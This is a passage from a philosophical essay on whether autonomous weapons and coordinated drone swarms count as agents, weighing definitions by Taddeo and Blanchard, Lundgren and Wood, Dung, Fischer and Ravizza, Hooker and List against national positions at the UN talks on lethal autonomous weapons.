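Even Taddeo and Blanchard's exclusion of the landmine for merely reacting to a trigger is shaky, because an incoming rocket triggers the interceptor in much the same way. A mine with a counter that made it explode only at the third footstep would have several internal states and respond differently to identical footsteps. Taddeo and Blanchard could reply that the person who steps on the mine is another agent intervening, but then so is the person who fires a rocket at the interceptor, and the interceptor would no longer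 qualify either.

A better defence of the definition rests on the words "to achieve a given goal". The interceptor changes its aim if the rocket's path changes, whereas the counting mine does nothing to make a third footstep more likely. Requiring a system to correct its behaviour towards a result would therefore exclude both mines, although it would include thermostats. On this reading, the definition depends mostly on the goal, which some researchers have tried to measure formally, and less on internal states than it seems to.

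In *From AI to Octopi and Back*, Figà-Talamanca objects to Floridi and Sanders's stricter test on the grounds that an octopus's arm meets all three conditions but is not an agent. About three-fifths of the animal's nervous system lies in its arms. When an octopus fetches an object, nerves in the arm determine where it bends, without direction from the brain, and a severed arm keeps its reflexes for up to three hours. Figà-Talamanca argues that the arm is still not an agent because its movements make sense only in relation to the whole octopus. Similarly, an AI system's behaviour makes sense only in relation to the people who use it or the wider system it belongs to.

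The argument is weakest on adaptability. Figà-Talamanca concedes that the octopus's central brain stores what the arms have touched, and credits the arm with adaptability only in coordinating sensation and movement. The arm may only be changing state under fixed rules. Still, the comparison raises the problem of where an agent begins and ends, which the three conditions do not address. A munition that someone else programmed, aimed and launched may be closer to an arm, which is part of a larger agent, than to a whole octopus.

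### Responsibility and legal review

Lundgren and Wood call Taddeo and Blanchard's definition "demanding" and reject it for several reasons, some of which concern only the weapon part. For example, the definition leaves out jamming and cyber-attacks because they exert no physical force. It also refers to the purpose of a deployment, so a missile-armed drone would stop being an autonomous weapon whenever people sent it out only for reconnaissance. One could fix these problems without changing the account of agency.

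Their objection to the word "agent" is more fundamental. In their view, an agent can take responsibility for genuine choices, and others can reasonably hold it responsible for them. Courts rely on this idea when they treat a competent adult differently from a child. A definition that requires weapons to be agents would then apply only to science fiction and be useless for debates about existing weapons.

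This is a good reason to be careful with the word "agent", but it does not show that the definition picks out the wrong weapons. Taddeo and Blanchard take the word from computer science, and their stated meaning does not include responsibility. If one replaced "artificial agent" with "machine", the conditions about internal states and goals would still cover the same weapons. Lundgren and Wood similarly allow that engineers and philosophers use "autonomy" in distinctly different ways. Whether only responsible agents are real agents is a question for the view that no weapon in use today is an agent.

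The thin sense still carries a practical danger, because readers may mistake it for the thick one. Timaite and Castelle point to a possible incentive to convince the public that AI models are "agentic", since this can shift blame away from companies and developers. An army or an arms manufacturer could have the same incentive after a weapon hits the wrong target.

On legal review, Lundgren and Wood object that Taddeo and Blanchard's definition makes all autonomous weapons illegal. The First Additional Protocol requires states to review new weapons, and it prohibits attacks with weapons whose effects the attacker cannot limit as the Protocol requires. Lundgren and Wood argue that reviewers could not approve a system that can change its internal states and perhaps its programming. The only reasonable response would then be a complete ban, so the definition would settle a debate it was supposed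 to leave open.

This fails as an objection to the definition's wording. Under the definition, a weapon "may also" be able to change its transition rules, but it doesn't have to, so a weapon that never learns after launch can satisfy the definition and go through review like any other. The definition requires change only in internal states, and that cannot be enough to make a weapon illegal. An interceptor changes its internal state each time it updates a rocket's position. If this prevented a weapon from passing review, it would rule out weapons that navies have used for decades and that also fall under Lundgren and Wood's own base definition.

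Lundgren and Wood have a stronger case against how Taddeo and Blanchard use their own definition. Taddeo and Blanchard criticise the US and Red Cross definitions for leaving out the ability to adapt, which they consider characteristic of the latest and future weapons. Lundgren and Wood add that later papers by Taddeo and Blanchard rely on their own definition but make criticisms that apply only to weapons that learn in service. Those criticisms would not apply to a weapon with fixed rules, even though it meets the same definition.

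### Separate scales

Since the lower threshold excludes so little, the view depends on what it can say about differences above the threshold. Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023), in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, don't define agency as something that a system either has or lacks. They list four characteristics that tend to increase it, especially in combination:

- *underspecification*, the degree to which the system can accomplish a goal without anyone specifying how
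- *directness of impact*, the degree to which it affects the world without a human in between
- *goal-directedness*, the degree to which it acts as if someone had designed or trained it to achieve a quantifiable objective
- *long-term planning*, the degree to which it makes decisions that depend on one another over time, or predictions far ahead

Chan and colleagues distinguish agency from autonomy, which they say corresponds most closely to directness of impact. In their view, many factory robots are highly autonomous but have no agency, because the robots work within the confines of a factory and affect only the intended product. They also insist that calling a system agentic does not shift moral responsibility from people to the machine.

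A landmine has a very direct impact but scores close to zero on the other three characteristics in Chan and colleagues' list. A program that plans a month of air operations, and only shows the plan to officers, has little direct impact but may score high on the other three. The list therefore suggests that the program has more agency, whereas the functional definition covers something like the mine and leaves the program out.

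Dung (2025), in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, turns the list into a profile with five dimensions: goal-directedness, autonomy, efficacy (the ability to affect the world without help), planning, and intentionality (acting for reasons). Most dimensions have a minimal and a more demanding level. A system is minimally autonomous if it can start behaving without a prompt, and highly autonomous if it also relies more on what it has learned than on what its designer built in. Efficacy is absent if a human is fully in the loop, low if a human is on the loop, and high if the system acts on the physical world without human help or monitoring.

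A profile has no single total score, so one system may have more agency than another in some respects and less in others. The level *n* that Lundgren and Wood left open would have to be five numbers, and it might not be possible to rank two weapons overall. The searching swarm would have high efficacy without a supervisor but no intentionality, because Dung links intentionality to beliefs and an ability to reflect on one's reasons.

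Planning is harder to score, because Dung counts it only if the system has learned which steps lead to a goal. Suppose engineers write one swarm's planning rules by hand, then train another swarm until it plans the same way and freeze it before launch. Both would divide up the same area and hit the same targets, but only the trained swarm would count as planning. Dung argues that planning contributes to agency only if it is somewhat flexible, and that hard-wired behaviour is not. But after launch, the frozen swarm is no more flexible than the hand-written one. This part of the profile therefore describes how a weapon got its rules, which an observer in the field could not see and which may not affect what the weapon does.

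Ferreira (2026), in *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, treats agency as a matter of degree but sets a stricter minimum. A system needs at least some of each of five elements: perception, intent, constraint, feedback and "affective-conative inference", which means weighing what matters in the present situation in light of the system's commitments. If one is missing, the system is not an agent, however capable it is. The landmine clearly fails. An interceptor that ranks six rockets by how dangerous they are might pass, depending on whether ranking counts as weighing what matters. Above the minimum, a system has more agency the more fully each element is present. It does not need to have chosen its own goal. Ferreira uses the term "delegated agent" for an agent that acts on someone's behalf, under authority that the person can revoke. A weapon could therefore be an agent even though a commander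 supplied its goal.

Some philosophers object to treating agency as a matter of degree. van Lier and Muñoz-Gil (2024), in *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models*, argue that a system with some agent-like qualities is categorically different from one that has agency. A Mars rover does astonishing things by itself, but humans have prescribed what it ends up doing, and whether or how to explore is not up to the rover. The difference also affects how people should treat a system. They can rely on a machine without trusting it, and should keep fail-safes in place. van Lier and Muñoz-Gil propose that an agent's actions and goals must both depend partly on what that individual has learned and achieved over time. The swarm that avoids the ridge meets only part of this requirement, because its routes depend on its own losses but its goal does not.

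Someone who thinks agency comes in degrees can accept all these facts about the swarm and give it a high score for efficacy and a low one for autonomy. For many rules about weapons, such scores are more useful than a verdict on agency, because a regulator can directly restrict learning after deployment or unsupervised attack. But no score on these scales shows that anything is up to the swarm. If agency requires that something be up to the swarm, better planning and quicker reactions would make it more like an agent without making it one.

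## The view that no weapon in use today is an agent

Some people think that no weapon in service, including the swarm, is an agent. Several governments have defined autonomous weapons by abilities that no existing weapon has. Others hold that machines never decide anything, however complex they are. A weapon built next year might meet a government's definition, but no new weapon could disprove the second claim, which has to be judged on philosophical grounds.

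### British, French and Chinese thresholds

In 2017, British military doctrine on unmanned aircraft defined an autonomous system as one "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction". The system would use that understanding, and its perception of its surroundings, to choose actions that brought about a desired state. A 2016 British paper for the UN talks, which Taddeo and Blanchard reproduce, was stricter. Under its definition, the system would have to appreciate what the commander intended and, "perhaps more importantly why", and would "not merely follow a pattern of rules within defined parameters".

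Suppose a commander launches the radar-hunting swarm so that transport aircraft can cross a valley undetected, and the aircraft then turn back because of fog. An officer who knew the reason for the order would call off the attack. The swarm would destroy the radars anyway, and so fail the British test, because its program contains a signature and a search area but not the purpose of the attack.

In 2016, France described lethal autonomous weapons as future systems that "do not currently exist" and that would have no link of any kind to the military chain of command. It said a weapon that could cope alone in a military operation would probably have to learn, because nobody can program a response to every situation, especially in a city. A weapon that learned could select a target "independently from the criteria that have been predefined during the programming phase", and would therefore be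 unpredictable. The swarm does not fit this description either, because it attacks only what matches its stored signature.

In 2018 China listed five basic characteristics of autonomous weapons. The weapon is lethal, no human intervenes at any point in its task, and nobody can stop it once it has started. It kills and maims regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets, and it evolves, learning from its environment until its abilities exceed human expectations. A swarm that its operator can order home does not meet the third condition, whether or not it learns. In 2011 the Chinese military had used a much broader definition, which covered weapons that use AI to pursue, distinguish and destroy enemy targets automatically.

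These definitions usefully reserve the word "autonomous" for something that would be new. A machine that worked out for itself whom to attack would raise very different problems from a ship's gun that shoots at incoming missiles, and a common label may hide the difference. Norway drew a similar line in 2017, when it set aside weapons already in use that are "highly automatic" but operate within tight limits of space and time. A state that draws this line can ban the new kind of machine without scrapping defences its sailors have relied on for decades. Even Taddeo and Blanchard, who dislike high thresholds, accept that rules about future systems may help regulation get ahead of the technology.

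The thresholds also include two abilities that agents have, in the everyday sense of the word, but that thin accounts of agency leave out. The British test requires a weapon to understand the purpose of what it is doing, and the French test requires it to be able to go beyond its instructions.

### Renouncing weapons that nobody has

The 2017 doctrine also stated that Britain "does not possess fully autonomous weapon systems and has no intention of developing them". By the doctrine's own definition, nobody else possessed any either. The British campaign group Article 36 objected that such statements "could appear progressive without actually applying any constraint" on increasingly autonomous weapons. Taddeo and Blanchard quote this objection and add that people then group weapons below the threshold of full autonomy with merely automatic ones, and overlook the problems that the more autonomous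 weapons pose. In an Oxford lecture for the Changing Character of War Program, Heather Roff compared the British promise to a promise never to use unicorns in war. Roff argued that no commander would want a weapon outside the chain of command.

The same criticism applies to China's list. Humanitarian law already prohibits indiscriminate attacks, so a ban that covered only weapons with all five characteristics would add very little. A manufacturer could also avoid the ban by fitting an off switch.

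Defenders of a high threshold can reply that a weapon outside the definition is still subject to the law. Commanders must distinguish soldiers from civilians whatever they call the swarm. According to UNA-UK, a British charity that supports the United Nations, Britain took roughly this position at an earlier round of the UN talks, holding that existing international law was sufficient. But anyone who makes this reply concedes that the promise itself constrained nothing.

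A better reply is that the criticism concerns regulation, whereas the question here is about agency. A definition may suit a government and still correctly imply that the swarm does not understand its orders. If Britain had used one term for machines that understand intent and another for the weapons it was willing to restrict, Article 36 would have had much less to criticise, and the claim about today's weapons would have been just as true.

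The British threshold has a different weakness. Nobody has said what "understanding" requires. Taddeo and Blanchard judged in 2022 that AI systems were very unlikely to acquire such abilities. That judgement looks more doubtful now that people routinely give AI programs a loosely worded request and let them plan and carry out the steps. People will disagree about whether these programs understand the request or only appear to. Unless defenders of the test say in advance what a machine would have to do to pass, they can make it stricter each time one gets close. The French test is more definite because it compares the weapon's choice of target with written criteria.

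### Where these governments stand now

All three governments have since accepted, at least as a working text, the UN experts' characterisation of September 2026, which sets a much lower threshold because it requires neither understanding nor learning.

Britain had already replaced its doctrine in 2022. Lundgren and Wood describe the new definition as less strict but still narrower than the functional one. The accompanying promise now covers only "armed autonomous aircraft systems". In 2025 Britain supported the phrase "context-appropriate human judgment and control", according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*. During the final week of the talks it wanted the characterisation to describe what a system "can" do, and afterwards it warmly welcomed the group's report, according to a United Nations transcript. It has been more cautious about turning the text into law. Article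 36's *UK stays mute as France, Germany and 40 more states agree* notes that Britain did not join the 42 states that declared in September 2025 that the draft was ready for negotiation.

France did join them. *Make It or Break It* (Varella, 2025) reports that France also argued that the characterisation "should remain wide reaching". This is much broader than its 2016 position, which covered no existing weapon. In September 2026, its delegate told the United Nations meeting that France could accept the draft report as it stood.

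China also joined the consensus, but it still worried about covering old weapons. One proposal would have excluded a weapon only if people had determined both its target and the moment of engagement. According to the United Nations transcript of 1 September 2026, China's delegate objected that armies have used passively activated weapons since the First World War, and that the operators of these weapons cannot know the exact moment beforehand. The proposal would therefore have covered a large number of "non-autonomous weapons". If narrower wording could exclude such weapons, China had less need of its five characteristics.

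A high threshold nearly came back by accident in 2025, when some states wanted to add "identify" to the draft but meant different things by it. Some meant recognising an object that matches a target profile, while others also included developing the profile. According to Varella, the Red Cross warned that the second reading could limit the characterisation to weapons that set their own target profiles, which many autonomous weapons cannot do. The adopted text includes "identifying", but it also covers weapons whose target characteristics humans have determined, so the second reading is hard to defend.

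### Weapons that are "decided upon"

Israel took a more radical position in 2018, telling the other delegations that humans would always be the ones using weapons and that nobody should regard lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS) as "deciding" anything. Taddeo and Blanchard quote its statement that "Humans are always those who decide, and LAWS are decided upon." On this view, better sensors or planning would not bring a weapon any closer to deciding.

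Israel's position in 2026 fits with this. Its delegate told the United Nations meeting that the essential question was who determines the target, and that once people have determined it, they have already made the critical judgement. That seems right for the swarm sent against a particular column of tanks, but less obviously right for the swarm ordered to attack any tank in an area, since no person chose the eleven it destroyed.

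Israel could answer that nobody decided on those eleven tanks. A trawler's crew decide where and when to fish, and the mesh of the net determines which fish stay in, but no one concludes that the net made a decision. A process can settle an outcome without any human or machine having decided on it. This is the best way to understand the claim that machines never decide, and it is compatible with the functional definition, since the swarm may "select" its tanks as a net selects fish.

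But the comparison does not prove the claim. A net has no internal states and does not re-plan when a fish slips through. Someone who thinks agency comes in degrees will say that these differences between the net and the swarm are the ones that matter. Israel needs an argument that no amount of planning constitutes a decision.

Roff is sometimes cited for this view. In a passage that Lundgren and Wood quote, Roff calls machine autonomy "fundamentally different than philosophical or moral autonomy". Moral autonomy, unlike the mere ability to act without direction, belongs to beings with rights and duties. However, in the lecture for the Changing Character of War Program, Roff describes an autonomous weapon as having agency, though not moral agency, because it can plan and make decisions. Roff's distinction therefore supports a narrower conclusion than Israel's.

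Lundgren and Wood go further, holding that humans make choices while machines only "execute processes". They want it settled that machines never make decisions in a philosophically, ethically or legally relevant way, and that all machines are in this sense automatic. Yet in the same discussion they write that machines have been able only to execute processes "so far", which sounds like a claim about current technology. They also associate genuine choice with being a "first mover", someone who starts a chain of events rather than just passing it on. They admit in a footnote that one may not believe in first movers, but if there are none, humans also only execute processes.

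### The argument from responsibility

A stronger argument for the claim is based on responsibility. The argument is that if nobody could reasonably hold the swarm responsible for an attack, the attack was not the swarm's own act in the relevant sense. Battaglia (2026), in *Personal Autonomy and Autonomous Systems*, develops this argument using an account of control by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. On their account, a person is responsible for an action only if the process that leads to it, which they call the mechanism, responds to reasons and is the person's own.

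A mechanism responds to reasons if the person can recognise reasons for and against an action, including moral ones, and can act on them, even if the person does not always do so. A soldier who shoots a prisoner out of anger is responsible because, unlike someone having a seizure, he could have seen why he should not and could have held back.

We can test whether the swarm responds to reasons by considering what it would do if there were a good reason not to attack. The swarm breaks off when a radar stops transmitting, but only because it has lost its signal. If the radar were still transmitting after its crew had surrendered or friendly troops had captured the site, the swarm would attack, because these reasons to hold fire don't change the signal.

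Engineers could add a camera and a rule against attacking near a white flag. The swarm would then spare a crew that waved a flag but kill one that surrendered by radio. A soldier who understands why not to attack people who have surrendered needs no extra rule for the radio. The swarm responds only to particular signs that its designers anticipated, which falls well short of what Fischer and Ravizza have in mind. But the shortfall is one of degree, because they do not require perfect recognition, and a system trained on many kinds of surrender might recognise some that its engineers never listed.

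Ownership is harder for a machine to achieve. Fischer and Ravizza argue that people make a mechanism their own by coming to see themselves as the source of what they do and as fair targets for praise and blame. Most people do this as they grow up. The swarm records positions, tasks and losses, but nothing in that record amounts to the swarm seeing itself as answerable for anything. If it destroys an airport's weather radar, investigators can read its log, but the swarm cannot accept the blame or dispute it. Engineers could not fix this by storing "I am responsible" in its memory, because Fischer and Ravizza require people to form this view from evidence and do not count an implanted one.

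The swarm fails both conditions, as would the landmine, the interceptor and the loitering munition. Battaglia draws a stronger conclusion, that no machine could meet them, however sophisticated. Responsibility, in her view, exists only among beings who can demand reasons from one another, give them and recognise one another as moral equals. She takes this idea from the philosophers Stephen Darwall and Robert Brandom. This account of responsibility is plausible, but it does not follow that no machine could ever take part in such exchanges. Her main ground for ruling this out is that AI systems process inputs and produce outputs without entering into commitments, but whether a future system could enter into them is the point in dispute.

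Something can also be an agent without being responsible for what it does. A two-year-old who hides a sibling's toy does so on purpose but isn't morally responsible for it. Spiegel (2024), in *Criticizing Ethics According to Artificial Intelligence*, makes this point using Daniel Dennett's distinction between intentional and moral agents. Infants and complex animals are intentional agents but not moral ones, and Spiegel thinks some AI systems could be placed in the same category. A lack of responsibility rules out agency only if the word "agent" is reserved for those who can be responsible. Lundgren and Wood reserve it this way on practical grounds, but this is a choice about how to use the word.

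### Does the argument prove too much?

People who deny that machines can be agents often say that a swarm "only executes a program". The program does determine what the swarm does next, given its stored state and sensor readings. But physical laws also determine what a human brain does next, given its chemistry and the signals from the eyes and ears, except where they leave part of it to chance. If following fixed laws ruled out agency, nothing would be an agent.

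Fischer and Ravizza think people can be responsible even if everything they do is causally determined. Anyone who uses their account against the swarm therefore has to give up the objection that it merely runs a program. The swarm fails their test because its program is the wrong sort of mechanism.

Hooker (2018), in *Truly Autonomous Machines Are Ethical*, proposes a way to distinguish agents from other things without denying that agents' behaviour has causes. The proposal defines an action as behaviour that has a causal explanation, in terms of biology or circuitry, and can also reasonably be explained by the agent's reasons for it. A mosquito's bite has only a causal explanation, since it would be unreasonable to suppose that the mosquito deliberated. A hiccup is not an action either. Holding one's breath to stop hiccups is an action, because the person has a reason for it, even if a poor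 one. That reason still explains the behaviour even though the behaviour also has neurological causes.

Hooker applies this to a household robot whose owner knows its program and could, with enough time, predict everything it does. When the owner asks why it hasn't washed the dishes, the robot answers that its joints are beginning to rust. When the owner asks how it knows, it says that its mechanic found the rust at a check-up and advised it to avoid water until it has a new coating. Hooker says that if the owner can routinely have conversations like this with the robot, it is rational to regard it as an agent, even if its behaviour is predictable and an engineer implanted its goals.

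On this account, preprogramming alone cannot show that a weapon is not an agent, but the swarm still falls short of agency. When a drone turns north, an engineer can explain that another drone has crashed and left a gap in the search. The swarm's log may record "unit lost, sector reassigned", but the swarm cannot explain why the gap matters or take account of an objection that the sector is full of refugees. The reasons behind its behaviour belong to the people who designed and launched it.

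If a manufacturer added a language model that answered such questions fluently, Hooker's test would be harder to apply, because the answers might be made up afterwards and have no bearing on where the drones flew. Hooker requires only that it be reasonable to attribute the reasons to the machine, but this would hardly be reasonable if the drones would have flown the same route whatever the language model produced. Hooker also concedes that an owner could refuse to treat the robot as an agent and insist that it is only a cleverly programmed machine, but argues that people who *choose* to deal with a machine as an agent are committed to regarding it as one. Whether a machine is an agent would then depend partly on human habits, which is awkward if the question is about the machine itself.

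Hooker holds that unethical behaviour rests on incoherent reasons and is therefore not action at all. This has the even odder consequence that a soldier who massacres villagers is not exercising agency, which few people who worry about war crimes will accept. One can reject Hooker's claim about unethical behaviour and still keep the idea of two explanations, since bad reasons can explain what someone did.

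The fact that machines run programs is therefore not enough to show that no machine could ever decide. The claim that no weapon in use today is an agent is much better supported, at least for the kinds described here. These weapons fall far short of Fischer and Ravizza's conditions, and they also fail Hooker's more permissive test.

### Whether to regulate weapons that decide nothing

Many states have banned anti-personnel mines, though nobody thinks a mine is an agent. Varella mentions them alongside cluster munitions and nuclear weapons as cases in which states were unwilling to regulate only some types. States adopted each treaty because of what the weapons do to people, and a weapon can be too dangerous, too indiscriminate or too hard to control without deciding anything.

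People who agree that responsibility stays with humans disagree about new law. Israel, which says that humans always decide, was among five states that strongly opposed any new treaty or political declaration at the earlier round of talks that UNA-UK describes. In *Box V* (2026), a statement to the UN experts, Stop Killer Robots welcomed draft wording that responsibility and accountability "cannot be transferred to machines". In the same speech, published separately as *Statement on Box V* (2026), the coalition called for a legally binding instrument because it thinks people can be meaningfully responsible only if they have meaningful control over a weapon and understand how it works.

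Both sides can reason consistently from the shared premise that responsibility always lies with people. One side can conclude that the existing rules for people are enough. The other can worry that a person who launches a swarm over a city for six hours cannot foresee what it will hit, and so will be formally responsible for deaths they had no real power to prevent. Which side is right depends on how well commanders can predict and limit the swarm's effects, which the theory of agency does not cover.

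The engineer Ronald Arkin's case for autonomous weapons does not depend on machine agency either, since a well-made tool could have the advantages he claims. As Battaglia summarises it, such weapons may reduce casualties, aim more precisely and work without fatigue or emotional stress, so it could be unethical to do without them. Battaglia denies that machines have any moral agency and concludes that it is wrong to entrust them with authority over life and death, however advanced they are.

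The claim that machines never decide is a problem for some of its supporters. A common objection to autonomous weapons, which Taddeo and Blanchard report, is that a machine violates a person's dignity if it decides to kill them. If machines never decide, this never happens. Defenders of the objection can instead say that it is wrong to kill someone when no human being has decided that this particular person should die. This version applies to both the swarm and the landmine, whether or not either is an agent.

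## Whether a coordinated drone swarm is an agent

Each drone in a swarm may be a fairly simple machine, and flying beside others does not make it an agent. The swarm as a whole might still be one, because groups can have properties that their members lack. A company, for example, can be bankrupt while all its employees are solvent. There is no standard way to decide whether a swarm is an agent. *Just aware enough* (2026), a paper on awareness in artificial systems, finds little guidance on when to evaluate such systems as individuals and when as a collective.

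How much the robots in a swarm work out for themselves depends on the method engineers use to coordinate them, as Ekelhof and Persi Paoli (2020) explain in *Swarm Robotics*, a study for the UN's disarmament research institute.

### Four methods of coordination

The simplest method is choreography, in which designers decide before a light show where each drone will be at every moment. At the 2018 Winter Olympics, Intel flew 1,218 drones, then a world record, and an external computer commanded each of them. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli rate that display's decision-making autonomy at zero. If a drone drops out of a purely choreographed show, it leaves a hole in the picture because no other drone has instructions to move. A Chinese company that flew 1,108 drones in 2017 credited them with "independent thought" because a drone would land by itself if it fell out of step with the rest, but one extra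 rule would be enough to produce that behaviour.

Flocking rules leave more open. In the 1980s the computer animator Craig Reynolds found that simulated birds, which he called boids, would fly in a convincing flock if each followed three rules. University of Alaska Fairbanks' *Boids* describes them as follows:

- *Separation*: steer away from a neighbour that is too close.
- *Alignment*: adjust your velocity towards the average velocity of your neighbours.
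- *Cohesion*: move towards the average position of your neighbours.

If *v* is a drone's current velocity, its next velocity is roughly *v′ = v + aS + bL + cK*, where *S*, *L* and *K* are the corrections from the three rules. The programmer chooses the weights *a*, *b* and *c*, and how near another drone must be to count as a neighbour. If a drone at the edge of the flock swerves east to avoid a mast, the average heading each neighbour steers towards shifts slightly east, so they turn too, and then their own neighbours turn. The turn spreads through the flock, although no drone leads or has information about the flock as a whole. The programmer fixed how each drone responds to its neighbours, but the flock's shape and course depend on where the drones start and what they meet.

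Flocking keeps drones together but does not assign them tasks. Engineers can use an auction for that. Each drone calculates a figure for the resources it would use on a task and sends it to the others as a bid, and the lowest bid wins. Auctions belong to a family of methods called consensus algorithms, in which robots exchange messages until they converge on one answer. People set the kinds of task, the bid formula and the rule for picking a winner, but not which drone gets each task.

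In joint training, drones learn to divide up work without anyone writing rules for it. Developers run simulated drones through many practice missions and give the whole group one score, such as the area photographed minus a penalty for collisions. A learning algorithm adjusts the drones' neural networks so that the score tends to rise. Often, a separate network called a critic receives every drone's sensor data during training and estimates how well the group is doing. The finished product omits the critic, and each drone flies using its own network, which no longer changes. One drone might regularly hang back and relay radio messages for the others, though no programmer described that role.

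| Method | What people fix before launch | What the drones settle in flight |
|---|---|---|
| Choreography | Every drone's path | Almost nothing |
| Flocking rules | How each drone responds to its neighbours | The group's shape and course |
| Task auction | The bidding formula and the rule for winning | Who does which task |
| Joint training | The score, the practice missions and the frozen networks | Roles, routes and timing |

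All four are preprogrammed in the sense that the rules no longer change after launch.

### How three drones repair a plan

Suppose that three drones have to photograph three flooded areas, A, B and C, and that the photography itself takes no time. The table gives the minutes each drone needs to reach each area from its starting point.

| | Area A | Area B | Area C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone 1 | 2 | 5 | 9 |
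| Drone 2 | 4 | 3 | 6 |
| Drone 3 | 8 | 7 | 4 |

Every drone runs the same short program. The drones auction an area if no drone has photographed it and no drone still in radio contact is assigned to do so. Each bids the earliest minute at which it could arrive, after finishing any area it has already won. At launch, they auction all three areas. Drone 1 wins A with a bid of 2, drone 2 wins B with 3, and drone 3 wins C with 4.

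One minute into the flight, drone 2 fails and its radio goes silent. B again has no photograph and no drone on the way, so the other drones hold another auction. Drone 1 will reach A at minute 2 and needs 3 more minutes to fly from A to B, so it bids 5. Drone 3 will reach C at minute 4 and needs 4 more minutes from there, so it bids 8. Drone 1 gets the job and reaches B at minute 5.

The second auction uses the same instructions as the first. The program has no rule for repairing plans, or for the case in which drone 2 fails while drone 1 is on its way to A, though an observer might say that the group noticed its loss and repaired its plan. The programmer didn't need to anticipate this particular failure and may never have thought about it.

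### Perdix and later trials

The best-known military demonstration took place in October 2016 at China Lake in California, where three F/A-18 fighter jets released 103 Perdix drones, each with a wingspan of about 30 centimetres. According to International Business Times' *Military Drones*, the drones flew four missions, hovering over targets in three and forming a circle 100 metres wide in the fourth. The US Department of Defense reported that the drones showed collective decision-making, adaptive formation flying and "self-healing".

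William Roper, who directed the office that sponsored the test, said that Perdix drones "are not pre-programmed synchronized individuals". He called them "a collective organism, sharing one distributed brain for decision-making", and said the swarm had no leader and could adapt when drones joined or left. Ball (2017), in *US DoD Releases Micro-Drone Swarm from Fighter Jets*, adds that the swarm has no exact plan for performing the task before its release.

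Roper's denial is fair if "pre-programmed" means choreographed like a light show. Officials asked for a flight plan for each drone, but there were none to give them because the drones work out their paths as they fly. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli report that the planners had to shift from "you need a flight plan" to "you need a box", a block of airspace in which the drones could choose their routes. But people still chose the missions and the box. They also gave the drones "plays", according to Air & Space Magazine's *Drones Swarm Like Gnats in Navy Video*, because one person cannot steer so many aircraft at once. The swarm worked out which drone flew where and how the rest adjusted when one left.

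None of this requires rules that change after launch, so Perdix could still be preprogrammed in the sense used for the survey drones. The "distributed brain" is a metaphor. In a typical swarm, each robot runs its own copy of the algorithm and exchanges messages with the others, as the three survey drones do.

A civilian research team from Delft, Liverpool and Nijmegen built a swarm of camera drones to search unfamiliar buildings for dummies that stood in for disaster victims. This swarm was further from choreography in one respect, because nobody could have planned its paths in advance without a map of the rooms.

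Recent military trials show how widely armies and manufacturers now pursue coordinated drones. *Sweden unveils drone swarm to be paired with ground troops* (Gosselin-Malo, 2025) describes a demonstration video in which ten quadcopters take off in formation and send footage to operators on the ground. In June 2026, Italy's Leonardo and Turkey's Baykar completed a first phase of live flights for K-SWARM, a programme to improve coordination between crewed and uncrewed aircraft (Singsit, 2026, *Leonardo and Baykar complete first K-SWARM live flight tests in Türkiye*). Aviation Week's *Thales Readies Drone Swarming System In Trials* covers flight trials of SwarmMaster, which is meant to let drones work together under a single operator. In November 2026, the US Army held a live-fire demonstration in Germany that combined coordinated drone strikes with uncrewed ground vehicles and existing missile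 systems (Singsit, 2026, *US Army tests drone swarms and armed ground vehicles in Germany*).

These trials may look like stronger evidence of agency than they are. In the Swedish trial, people received the video, and the ten quadcopters could have kept formation by following stored paths, flocking rules or orders from a lead drone. K-SWARM links crewed and uncrewed aircraft, and a crew could be assigning every task or only the overall mission. When one operator controls many drones, software presumably handles much of the spacing and routing, but it could run on one central computer or on every drone. "Coordinated" strikes could mean that the drones divided the targets among themselves or that a soldier assigned one to each. Reports of swarms in combat are ambiguous in the same way.

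### Beliefs, goals and actions of a group

The strongest philosophical case for calling a swarm an agent comes from work on companies, courts and states. Christian List and Philip Pettit developed a theory of when such a group is an agent in its own right. List's *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (2021) extends the theory to machines. On this account, an intentional agent has states that represent how things are, states that encode its goals, and the ability to act on its surroundings to pursue those goals in line with its representations.

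The survey drones arguably have all three. They share a record of which areas they have photographed and which drone is heading where. They keep holding auctions for an unphotographed area until one of them covers it, so coverage works as a goal. Their flights depend on both the record and the goal. If a faulty message recorded area B as finished, the group would act on that error, much as a person acts on a false belief, and send no drone there.

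The group can even have a "belief" that most of its members would reject. Suppose three drones have to report whether a lorry can cross a bridge, which requires an intact deck and a dry approach road. They take a majority vote on each condition and derive their report from the two results.

| | Deck intact? | Road dry? | Can a lorry cross? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Drone 2 | Yes | No | No |
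| Drone 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Swarm | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Two of the three drones would output no, but the swarm outputs yes. Such gaps are important in List and Pettit's theory. They showed that a group which wants consistent views cannot in general settle each question by majority vote. In extreme cases, a group may hold a view that no member shares. So polling a group's members does not always reveal what the group "thinks". However, the example also shows that a few lines of code are enough to produce such a view.

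List has a further argument for regarding group agents as real. If scientists cannot explain something's behaviour without ascribing a property to it, they have a provisional reason to believe it has that property. Economists explain firms' behaviour by treating them as pursuing profit, and scholars of international relations explain the Cold War as a contest between two states with aims. If no explanation without group aims would do as well, the aims are probably real. A crowd of pedestrians does not meet this test because ascribing a purpose to it does not help explain its behaviour.

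Coordination alone does not make a group an agent. List holds that when workers strike or villagers build something together, the agents are still the individual people, even if they share an intention. A swarm of drones that only compare bids is different, because the drones have nothing comparable to the villagers' own reasons for joining in. If the individual drones are not agents, then either the swarm as a whole is an agent or there is no agent.

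This makes "group agent" a slightly misleading description of a swarm. A group agent in List and Pettit's usual sense has members who are already agents. Pettit (2023) distinguishes five elements of group agency, including flexibility in pursuing a purpose, the acquiescence of individual members, a voice that speaks for the group and a capacity for commitment. The survey swarm has some flexibility, but its drones can't acquiesce because they have no way to refuse, and nothing in the auction lets the swarm make or keep a commitment.

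A coordinated drone swarm is like a single machine whose parts communicate by radio instead of wires. List treats agency as something that biological, electronic or social hardware can support. On that view, spreading the electronic hardware across several drones should not in itself affect whether the system is an agent. There would be equally good reason to call a single computer in a van an agent if it ran the same auction and steered three cameras on rails.

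The survey drones are in one way easier to treat as a single agent than a committee is. Some critics of List and Pettit doubt that treating a group of people as an agent helps to predict it, because its members act strategically. A committee member may misstate an opinion to steer the final vote, whereas the drones bid honestly because their program gives them no alternative.
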